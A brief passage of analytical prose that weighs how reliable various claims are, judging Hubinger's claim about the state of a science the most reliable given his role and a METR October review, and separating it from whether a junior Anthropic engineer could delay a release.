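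Hubinger's claim is the most reliable, because he runs the relevant work and METR's October review is consistent with what he said. But his claim is about the state of a science, so it could be true whether or not a junior engineer at Anthropic can get a release postponed.
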